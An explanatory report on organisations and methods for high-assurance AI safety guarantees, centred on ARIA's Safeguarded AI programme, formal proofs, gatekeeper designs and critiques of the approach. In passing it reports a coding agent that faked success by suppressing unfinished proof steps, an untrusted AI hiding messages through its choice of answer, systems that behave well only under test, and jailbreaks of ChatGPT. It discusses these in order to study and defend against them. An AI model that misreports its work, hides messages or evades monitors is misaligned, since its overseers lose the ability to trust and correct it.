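# Organisations that build the field of high-assurance AI safety guarantees: how they are designed, run and judged

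## What a safety guarantee is and why a field has to be built for it

High-assurance AI safety tries to justify confidence in an AI system with evidence that other people can check, up to and including mathematical proof. Its most demanding product is the quantitative safety guarantee, a proved upper bound on the chance or size of a harm under stated assumptions. Regulators already require strict certification of a comparable kind for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Nobody can yet certify a large AI system acting in the open world in this way. A few public agencies, philanthropic funds and nonprofits pay for and connect the researchers who are trying. The best documented of these efforts is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

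### Testing and proving

Suppose a small program stores 100 bytes of data, in positions 0 to 99, and answers requests from a network. Each request gives a start *i* and a length *k*, and the program sends back *k* bytes beginning at position *i*. It must never read outside its 100 bytes, because the memory beyond them may contain somebody's password. The programmer therefore adds a check, so that the program serves a request if *i* + *k* ≤ 100 and refuses it otherwise.

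A tester sends the program a hundred million random requests and sees no stray read. On ordinary hardware *i* and *k* are 64-bit numbers, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible requests, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the tester has tried almost none of them. A proof covers them all. The program reads only when *i* + *k* ≤ 100, and every position it reads lies between *i* and *i* + *k* − 1, so the position is at most 99 and no request can cause a stray read.

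That argument wrongly assumes that the computer adds the way ordinary arithmetic does. Addition on 64-bit numbers wraps round to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. When *i* is 2⁶⁴ − 1 and *k* is 2, the computed sum is 1, so the check passes and the program reads far outside its data. Roughly one random request in 10¹⁷ triggers this fault, so the hundred million tests will almost certainly miss it. But anyone who redoes the proof with machine addition gets stuck at the step that fails. Rewriting the check as *k* ≤ 100 and *i* ≤ 100 − *k* removes the fault, and the proof then works.

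Clean test records also support weaker predictions than one might expect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a rule of thumb: after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other knowledge of the system, the chance of another *n* hours without a failure is about even. The rule follows if the failure rate λ is constant and every rate seemed equally likely before the test. After *n* clean hours, the probability density for each rate is *n*·e^(−λ*n*), and the chance of surviving *n* more hours at that rate is e^(−λ*n*). Averaging over all rates gives one half. Airliners may have at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than a century.

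Even the modest inference from test results is shaky for AI systems, because it requires the tests to resemble later use. Users look for inputs that the testers missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet people found ways round its safety precautions within a day. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

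Testing still has value. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if analysts who have examined a design are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Aircraft certification relies on this combination of analysis and testing.

### What a proof rests on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what is acceptable. For the small program, it might require that, for every *i* and *k*, each position the program reads lies between 0 and 99. A program that refuses every request also meets this specification, which shows how easily a specification can fall short of what its author wanted. Software called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows by the rules of logic. The trusted computing base is everything that has to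 be right for the proof to mean anything in practice. Here it includes the checker, the compiler, the processor and the description of how the processor adds.

A case from early 2026 shows the same parts in a full-scale program. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for writing and checking proofs. As Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean*, the AI then proved that for any data below one gigabyte, compressing and decompressing returns the original. In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, described using an AI agent to attack the result with automatically generated inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory fault in the Lean code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ layer beneath every Lean program,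 where the code added 24 to a requested size and the sum overflowed. It also found a way to crash the part that reads archive headers, for which nobody had written any theorems.

The attack covered one program over one weekend, so the clean result for the Lean code is little more than encouraging. Some of the credit also belongs to Lean's type system, because it rules out whole classes of memory error and the main theorem covers only files made by the program's own compressor. But the two faults were in the trusted computing base and in a component outside the specification, and both places are worth remembering when anyone offers a proof of safety.

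### Why people can use proofs from an AI they do not trust

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example. Suppose a program reports that no choice of true or false for *x* and *y* satisfies all four of these conditions: (1) *x* or *y*; (2) *x* or not *y*; (3) not *x* or *y*; (4) not *x* or not *y*. The answer alone gives no reasoning to inspect, but a proof certificate names the conditions to use at each step. If *x* is false, condition 1 makes *y* true and condition 2 fails, so *x* must be true. Then condition 3 makes *y* true and condition 4 fails. A checker that only follows these steps doesn't have to search, so it can be small. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel, which makes the final check, at about 5,000 lines of code, compared with millions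 for the software and libraries that help generate proofs.

With an arrangement like this, it does not matter whether the proof's author is trustworthy, which is useful because AI authors are fast but sometimes cheat. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human labour, whereas the AI company Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Philipp cites a coding agent that cheated by suppressing the proof steps it could not complete and reporting success. In Philipp's own system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, no human reviews either, and a written list records what users must still take on trust. When Philipp planted attacks, the verified checkers stopped every one, but the surrounding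 tools, which guard the specifications and the process, had six gaps before they were repaired.

The largest demonstration so far came in November 2026. It was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. One of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

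It is prudent to use several checkers because even a small one can be wrong. Lean's release notes (2026) describe a kernel flaw, fixed in July, that could let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. One answer is a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how one such checker was made.

No proof checker protects against a wrong specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots that error quickly, but most specifications of safe behaviour will be longer, and their errors will be harder to spot.

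### Why no single discipline can supply a guarantee for AI

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, contains a sample specification for an AI that controls a physical system. Written in symbols, it requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Nearly every word of this needs expert help, unlike "each position lies between 0 and 99".

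Logicians, mathematicians and programming-language theorists have to give the sentence an exact meaning. They need a single formal language that can describe power grids, probabilities and counterfactuals, and rules for what counts as a proof about them.

Control engineers can prove things about how a physical system moves over time without simulating every path. They often use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the system a number, rather like an energy. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable. Checking that the number falls is usually much easier than finding the function, so a Lyapunov function can serve as a certificate of stability. Where no person could write one down, machine-learning researchers can train a neural network to find it. They also have to train the AI controller to be simple enough to verify.

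Security engineers assume that somebody wants the guarantee to fail. They look for faults in the trusted computing base, like the one in Lean's runtime, and work on how a regulator can tell that a certificate belongs to the system actually running. No theorem will produce the figure of 1 in 10,000, so somebody has to decide which harms count and how much risk the people affected should bear. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as Programme Director, looks to social choice theory, economics and psychology for fair ways to make those decisions.

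The contributions also have to fit one another. A control engineer's certificate cannot be used if the checker cannot represent continuous time. Likewise, a risk limit that citizens have agreed on cannot be used until someone translates it into the model's terms.

Some specialists doubt that it will ever be possible to give a guarantee about an AI component. Bloomfield and Rushby call existing proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" because they consider learned systems too opaque for the understanding that strong assurance requires. They would surround such components with simpler guards that engineers can verify in the usual way. Their objection applies more strongly to proofs about a neural network than to proofs about the guard around it. However, a guard that monitors a self-driving car has to perceive the road, which normally requires machine learning too.

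### The gap, and what field-building means

Little research had gone into quantitative guarantees by 2024. Dalrymple's explanation was that most people thought them impossible, or too slow and of too little value compared with using the most advanced AI models directly. ARIA had an interest in calling the area neglected, since its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists being under-explored among the conditions for any research area ARIA enters. But an outside catalogue of AI safety research also suggests that few people work in the area. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates the equivalent of 10 to 100 people working full time.

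Ordinary funding is poorly suited to this problem. A typical research grant pays one group for results that its own discipline will publish. But a modelling language meant for half a dozen disciplines is of little use until other groups adopt it. Companies have weak reasons to pay for an open proof format that their competitors can use for free. They have made a lot of progress on generating proofs, as the AI-written proofs of 2026 show, but there is much less sign of them producing agreed, checkable descriptions of a hospital or an electricity grid, or of what counts as harm there.

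Field-building means providing the people, funding, shared tools and meeting places that a research area needs, rather than doing the research itself. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a call for small projects, covers, for example, events, training to help engineers use the programme's modelling framework, and good-faith criticism of the programme's assumptions.

The Riemann proof shows the value of such work. Lean's users could certify it within a day because they had spent years building Mathlib, a shared library begun in 2017 that now has over 700 contributors and already contained a vetted statement of the hypothesis. Another AI-written proof of 2026, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, many of them not in Mathlib. In November, the mathematician who writes Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have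 checked the hardest definitions carefully. Both proofs went through the same kind of machine check, but outsiders have far better grounds for relying on the Riemann proof. No library like Mathlib exists to support a formal definition of harm to a patient.

### From verified compilers to ARIA's programme

The work grew out of software verification. In 2009, Xavier Leroy described CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and Gerwin Klein and colleagues described seL4, the core of an operating system, with the same kind of proof. The US defence research agency DARPA then put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles under its HACMS programme, which a 2017 paper reviews.

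Several researchers then proposed bringing this style of assurance to AI: Christian Szegedy in 2020, Jeannette Wing in 2021, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues and Stuart Russell in 2022, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in 2023. Dalrymple (2023) set out ARIA's interest in the area that November, and the first programme thesis followed in February 2024. The programme launched publicly in April (The Next Web, 2024). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives its budget as £59 million over four years. In May 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to the wider family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

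*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) covers a US National Science Foundation meeting on related questions. With Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the ARIA programme turned towards verification tools and, at first, cybersecurity. This work is due to finish at the end of 2027.

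## Deciding which kind of guarantee to pursue

Before a programme can recruit anyone, it has to decide whether its guarantee will be about the AI system itself, what the AI produces, how the AI was trained, or a larger system in which AI is one component. Each choice requires different specialists and supports a different promise. ARIA's programme began in 2024 with a mix of these aims and had settled on a narrower aim by 2026.

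### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues set one condition for each of the framework's three parts. The specification has to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to show that the AI meets the specification in the world model, through a proof certificate, a probability bound or something comparable. The world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should overestimate the range of possible effects.

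These three parts can describe both easy and nearly hopeless problems. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the original and to lack certain classes of security flaw. The world model only has to state the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another example, an AI designs geoengineering measures that verifiably stabilise the climate. There, the world model has to predict how the climate responds to each intervention, and nobody can yet write one to the standard a proof needs.

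The paper grades each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carry hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdict of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
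| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Components that AI writes and humans audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
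| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, plus a formula for how much a finite search has missed |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

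Each column has its own scale, so a 5 in one is not equivalent to a 5 in another. The corrected 100-byte program from the previous section would score about 3 for its specification and 10 for its proof.

Only verifier levels 8 to 10 count as strong. Level 7 falls short because, although its search would eventually try every possibility, nobody knows after a week of computing how much remains. Dalrymple set a slightly lower bar for ARIA's machine-learning work in 2024, accepting levels 7 to 9 provided that methods with only long-run guarantees included adversarial training. Level 10 adds little where a formal proof exists, because people can rely on a small program to check the proof without reading it themselves.

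Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and for self-driving cars in restricted settings. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of the world model for an economy or an ecosystem. A language model could draft it as a program that includes random choices, which experts would then audit. Alternatively, a learning system could keep many rival theories and weight them by how well they fit the data.

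A world model also has to handle quantities to which nobody can assign a probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty. The usual approach is to use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose engineers know only that a pump fails on a given day with a probability between 1 and 3 in 1,000, and that its backup fails, independently, with a probability between 1 and 5 in 100. The verifier takes the worst case, 0.003 × 0.05, and certifies that both fail with probability at most 0.00015. In general, an AI passes if the probability of harm is at most ε under every distribution in the set.

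The framework requires a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it earns no reward for optimising further. With the rewards usually used in machine learning, a higher score is always better. Specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, although nobody can formally define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian.

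### Proving properties of the AI system

The most direct aim is a theorem about the neural network. One method tracks the range of values that each unit can take. For example, suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that each compute max(0, *x*), and its output is the first unit minus the second. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 1. This bound holds for every input, but it is loose because the two units are always equal, which makes the true output always 0. Methods that also track how the units' values are related give tighter bounds but need more computation.

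Sanjit Seshia and colleagues work towards proofs of this kind under the name Verified AI. ARIA's 2024 thesis also included a plan to prune or otherwise simplify a powerful model into a controller that a verifier could handle. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would go further and replace the network with ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

A theorem about inputs and outputs can show, for instance, that slight changes to an image never change the label a network gives it. As Dalrymple points out, such a theorem cannot express physical safety, because harm occurs in the environment. Researchers therefore combine a small neural controller with a model of the system it controls. One of the certificates listed in Ammann's 2026 thesis, the supermartingale, assigns every state of the system a non-negative number that never rises on average as the system runs. If the number is at least 1 in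 every unsafe state and 0.001 at the start, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001. A neural network can search for a supermartingale and a checker can confirm it, as with Lyapunov functions.

Even when a network is small enough to analyse, modelling its surroundings may be easier than understanding it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess, which fit on a page, with a program that plays chess well. They leave open which task is easier in any given domain.

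### Proving what an untrusted AI produces

A programme can instead leave the AI unexamined and check its output. This idea grew out of proposals to split an AI's work among separate roles. *The Open Agency Model* (2023), by Eric Drexler, argues against merging planning, action and auditing into a single opaque process, though one capable model could fill several of the roles. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), by Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, had already described a specific design. AI services would help people write a world model and state what they want. A verified simulator would look for ways each candidate plan could go wrong. The people affected would then bargain over the plans and decide whether to deploy one.

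The design depends on four hypotheses:

- People can fully understand a predictive model detailed enough to guide humanity through the period of acute AI risk.
- There is a list of understandable features of the future such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely.
- A checker will be able to put high-confidence bounds on a trained AI's behaviour, soon enough for the important players to switch to this approach.
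- Designers can limit how far ahead an AI optimises, so that it does not lock in its choices.

Dalrymple expected any false hypothesis to show up before deployment and make the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That depends on the reviewers noticing what their model leaves out, and critics of the approach doubt that they would.

Dalrymple later said that ARIA's 2024 thesis had made the post largely outdated. In the thesis, the checking role became a "gatekeeper". Frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, then search for a proof that an AI controller meets the specification. A formally verified proof checker would test whether the proof holds.

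Proving that a controller will be safe for years may be impossible, but the gatekeeper can work with proofs that cover a much shorter period. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes an arrangement called the black-box simplex architecture. For example, an AI might control the flow of water into a tank that overflows above 100 litres, adding up to 10 litres a minute. A simple backup controller can shut the valve within a minute, while at most 10 more litres enter, so it can prevent an overflow from any level up to 90 litres. When the tank holds 84 litres, the gatekeeper lets the AI add 5 litres over the next minute, because the level would only reach 89. Adding 8 would bring it to 92, so the backup takes over instead and keeps the tank at 94 or less. The proof covers only the tank and the valve over two minutes, so it works for an AI of any size.

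An untrusted AI could also send hidden messages through its choice among correct answers. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many useful tasks have more than one correct answer, and for those Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

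The 2026 thesis keeps the untrusted AI and the checker but applies them mainly to things that AI makes. Fleets of AI agents would write code, chip designs, cryptographic components and scientific models, each with a proof that a checker accepts before anyone uses the result. This approach does not require governments to agree to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, which Ammann now thinks is less likely to happen in time. It puts more weight on the specifications and assumptions, because people still have to read those carefully.

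This aim can produce useful results early, without a general theory of safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in approved places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

### Guarantees about learning

Learning theorists prove statements about a training method, and these statements apply to every system trained that way. In a simple classical result, a learner chooses one of *N* possible rules, and the chosen rule fits all *n* independently drawn training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − *η*, the rule will be wrong on at most a fraction (ln *N* + ln(1/*η*))/*n* of new cases from the same source.

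For a million possible rules and *η* = 0.01, the numerator is about 18.4, so guaranteeing an error rate below one in a million takes about 18 million examples. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so the numerator grows to 11 billion and the same guarantee takes 11 quadrillion examples. Large networks do far better in practice than this crude count suggests, and theorists are looking for sharper results that explain why.

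Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "cautious scientist" AI that would offer a different kind of guarantee. Its neural networks would estimate how plausible each theory of the world is given the data, and the estimates should approach the correct probabilities as training continues. Developers could keep training the system while it runs, or estimate the remaining error by sampling.

A good theorem of this type would save repeated work, since its guarantee would apply to each new system. But the classical results cover narrow measures of performance and assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that new cases will differ, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

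### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim might be that a driverless shuttle will injure fewer than one person per 100 million kilometres. The argument divides this into claims about braking, perception and maintenance, and supports each with suitable evidence, such as proofs, tests, operating records or expert judgement.

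The steps between claims need as much care as the evidence. If two sensors each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times and fail independently, both miss it at most once in a million times. But fog might make both sensors fail at once, and without independence the evidence only supports a limit of once in 1,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby work in this tradition. The UK's AI Safety Institute was analysing safety cases for AI in 2024, and Dalrymple planned to contribute to that work. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to present a positive safety case, based on theoretical arguments, empirical arguments or both. They note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

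An assurance case can cover parts that nobody knows how to formalise, so a regulator can use one today. However, no machine can check the whole argument, which may combine a precise theorem with a guess. A programme that pursues one of the other aims will still need an assurance case to connect its theorem to a decision about deployment.

### How doubt about the model limits the guarantee

A proof shows that harm is unlikely if the model is right. Let H mean that harm occurs and V that the model is valid. Then

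P(H) = P(H | V) × P(V) + P(H | not V) × P(not V).

If the proof shows that P(H | V) is at most ε, and experts judge that P(not V) is at most δ, then the total risk P(H) is at most ε + δ, because P(V) and P(H | not V) cannot exceed 1.

With ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.010001. Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the bound only to 0.010000001, while halving δ, the doubt about the model, nearly halves it. No proof can guarantee the sample specification in ARIA's first thesis, a chance of harm below 1 in 10,000, while δ is 0.01. Proofs are much easier to count and celebrate than reductions in δ, so a programme needs to deliberately fund work on reducing δ.

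The bound assumes that harm always follows when the model is wrong. A monitor can lower the bound by comparing observations with the model's predictions and switching to a safe backup when they disagree. If separate evidence shows that the monitor and backup prevent harm in 99% of the cases where the model is wrong, the bound falls to 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000.

Doubt also builds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step. If a policy is proved safe in that model for *n* steps, it stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and one step per second, this lower bound is about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. One response is to certify the AI for a short period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it is certified again.

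Modellers can reduce δ by widening the set of possibilities the model allows, but a wider set makes the theorem harder to prove. A model that allows anything to happen is certain to be valid, but it can't be used to prove anything. So the dispute over provable safety is largely about whether a given problem has a model wide enough to trust and narrow enough to be useful.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world

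Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, thinks such models are rare. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Parts of reality are also unknown. Biologists cannot explain much of the RNA in the human body, so Hatfield-Dodds reckons that DNA synthesisers would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology to meet a requirement to prove their products safe for humans.

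Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification makes a similar case. Ammann considers the essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk the most substantial criticisms. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and that engineers can only estimate how physical systems will behave. For example, engineers formally checked computer designs for the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover, but the checks proved nothing about the landing itself. On DNA, Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating the entire human body.

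Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. For a virus, it would be enough to model each viral protein against each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any of them can get the virus into the cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it is far easier than simulating a body. Ammann admits that the wider defence system built around it is beyond current capabilities. The test also doesn't cover toxins, which are part of the framework paper's DNA screening example.

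Omohundro gives a different answer in a comment under Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This plan is much more plausible because the theorem is about a machine, and the board handles the difficult biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues add two general replies. The first, which is sound, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that if an AI can reliably plan a catastrophe, accurate models of the world must be possible. But this shows only that the AI could have such a model, which is little help if people cannot extract or audit it in time.

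This objection applies most strongly to gatekeepers for AI that acts in the physical world and to proofs about neural controllers. It also applies to learning theory, which assumes that the future resembles the past. It matters much less for software, where the world model describes inputs, attackers and a processor, but the faults in Lean's runtime and in the archive reader, described in the previous section, show that it still applies there.

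### Whether anyone can specify harm

Advocates are as frank as critics about how hard it is to write a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a detailed model of what people do with advice, and that people disagree about what harm is. Measurable substitutes are risky because a capable AI can satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. Learning the specification from human behaviour does not solve the problem, since even unlimited data usually fit several different sets of preferences.

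Ammann's main reply is to specify less. A power-grid controller needs limits on voltage and frequency, which people can write without defining human welfare. In the tank example, the gatekeeper checks only that the backup can still recover. AI systems can also search a draft specification for surprising consequences, which people then correct. Dalrymple compares the approach to law, which has reduced harm by clearly prohibiting definitely bad acts, without a complete account of the good.

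These replies are convincing for engineered systems but much less so for AI that deals with people. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, since Ammann recommends the approach for AI that may be capable of doing so. The proof of uniqueness is a partial answer, because it leaves the AI almost no room to persuade anyone. The same commenter asked how much valuable work an AI could do under that restriction.

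Critics sometimes ask for more certainty than the framework offers. Dickson thought its advocates were promising failure rates of effectively zero, but Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about the 2024 paper, although calling safety "guaranteed" makes this easy to misunderstand.

Harm is hard to specify under all four aims, since even a learning theorem needs a definition of error. An assurance case handles this problem best because people can write the definition in ordinary language and record disagreement about it. For proofs about software, the problem is smallest when the property is technical, such as staying inside allotted memory.

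### Large networks and the competition

A third objection is that large neural networks are too big to verify. Hatfield-Dodds says formal tools are far from able to verify even a model with a few billion parameters. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics but make the conclusions irrelevant, much as the proof about the 100-byte program went wrong because it assumed ordinary addition.

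The advocates largely accept this objection. Ammann agrees about large models and bases the guarantee on the formal world model. Omohundro recommends range-tracking methods for simpler networks but does not expect them to be practical for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Both would put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The objection is therefore close to decisive against proving properties of a frontier model, but it does not rule out proofs about small controllers or about an AI's products.

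Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools will prevent dangerous AI. Machine learning will outperform explicit software at many tasks, so companies will keep using it. And a tool that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as somebody writes a loop that queries it for the next step and carries out the answer. Omohundro agrees that this conversion is easy and concludes that computers and other infrastructure must themselves resist subversion. Securing that infrastructure is a much larger project than building one safe system, and it needs wide adoption.

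There was also doubt that AI would speed up the work in time. Dickson expected it to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would help with models and specifications. That difference has persisted so far and matters to anyone planning a budget.

### Choosing a domain along with an aim

Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, chaotic systems or problems that depend on what particular people do. It suits domains that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. This leaves the case for it open to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, in a comment under Ammann's essay, that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary.

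ARIA's turn to cybersecurity only partly addresses the complaint. Models and specifications are easiest to write for software, and attackers with AI make better software urgent. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes more secure software but does not regard it as an AI safety agenda. Another commenter replied that the leading companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a careful developer achieves little if a careless developer ends up with its model. That is a reason to work on security, but it does not show that the same methods will ever contain an AI that works in the open world.

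Ammann plans to extend the methods step by step, from ordinary programs to software with many interacting processes, then to hardware and to systems that control physical equipment. In harder domains, such as models of climate, epidemics or the economy, where even the causes are uncertain, Ammann expects verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A minister could use such a proof to confirm that the parts of a forecast agree with one another, but would still have to judge whether to believe the forecast.

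## Choosing the form of organisation

The kind of guarantee a programme pursues affects the kind of organisation it needs. A learning theorist mostly needs a salary and a few years without interruption. An open-source verification toolkit needs engineers who will maintain it for several years, and a guarantee for an electricity grid needs someone the grid's operators will listen to. The organisations now working on guarantees range from a public agency allowed to spend £184m in a year to a seminar series that once ran for six months on $6,000.

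### An agency that bets on its directors

ARIA began on 26 January 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. It recruits scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as Programme Directors. Each designs a programme, leads the choice of its projects, and can expand or stop them as results come in. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists 86 staff and 15 programmes in March 2026.

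ARIA's active research agreements were then worth £514m. Safeguarded AI's £59m budget would be roughly 11% of that, though comparing a budget with a total of signed agreements gives only a rough share. Most of ARIA's other programmes cover subjects unrelated to AI safety, such as brain interfaces, respiratory viruses and computer hardware. Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple founded, is now putting £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware secure.

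The main advantage of an agency such as ARIA is that it is free to stop projects. In 2025–26 ARIA spent £152.3m, almost £32m less than Parliament had authorised, and did not count this as a failure. It adjusts funding during the year and does not try to spend up to its limit. An agency that had to spend its whole budget by March would have a reason to keep funding weak projects.

That freedom makes funding less certain for researchers. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of Safeguarded AI funding for physical applications, although it let existing projects finish. ARIA's own funding is also not guaranteed for the length of a four-year programme, because Parliament approves its spending one year at a time.

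A new agency takes time to get started. In 2024–25, its second full year, ARIA spent £16.5m on research and £14.2m on everything else. The following year it spent £128.5m on research, 84% of its total spending. A government that wants to start a programme quickly would do better to place it in an existing agency.

Relying on individual directors is risky, and two ARIA programmes show the value of a deputy. Work on Collective Flourishing, which concerns tools for public deliberation, has stopped while its director is on extended leave. When Dalrymple chose to move from director of Safeguarded AI to technical adviser, Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over with no change to the contracts for its main toolkit.

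ARIA's chief executive also knows this subject unusually well. Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026, created HACMS, the DARPA programme that put verified software into real vehicles. With that experience, Fisher can question a programme like Safeguarded AI more closely than most agency heads could, but may also be more inclined than most to believe in it.

Finally, a national agency mostly builds the field in its own country, which is a drawback when so few people worldwide specialise in guarantees. In 2025–26, only about 15% of the research money ARIA awarded went abroad.

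### Open calls for grants

In an open call, outside researchers propose the projects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, launched one called the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started with over £15m, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called "a meaningful addition" to the field's funding. Its backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia, several charities, ARIA, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

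UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that total support had grown to £27m by the time of the first 60 awards. That would average about £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. Individual grants ran from £50,000 to £1m, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, and its alignment researchers can advise grant holders throughout a project, which few charities could offer.

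The Alignment Project was quick for a government fund. It launched on 30 July 2025 and set a deadline of 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Ministers announced awards in eight countries on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In under seven months, the institute and its reviewers sorted through more than 800 applications from 42 countries. A director who commissions work personally could hardly have found so many possible recruits in that time.

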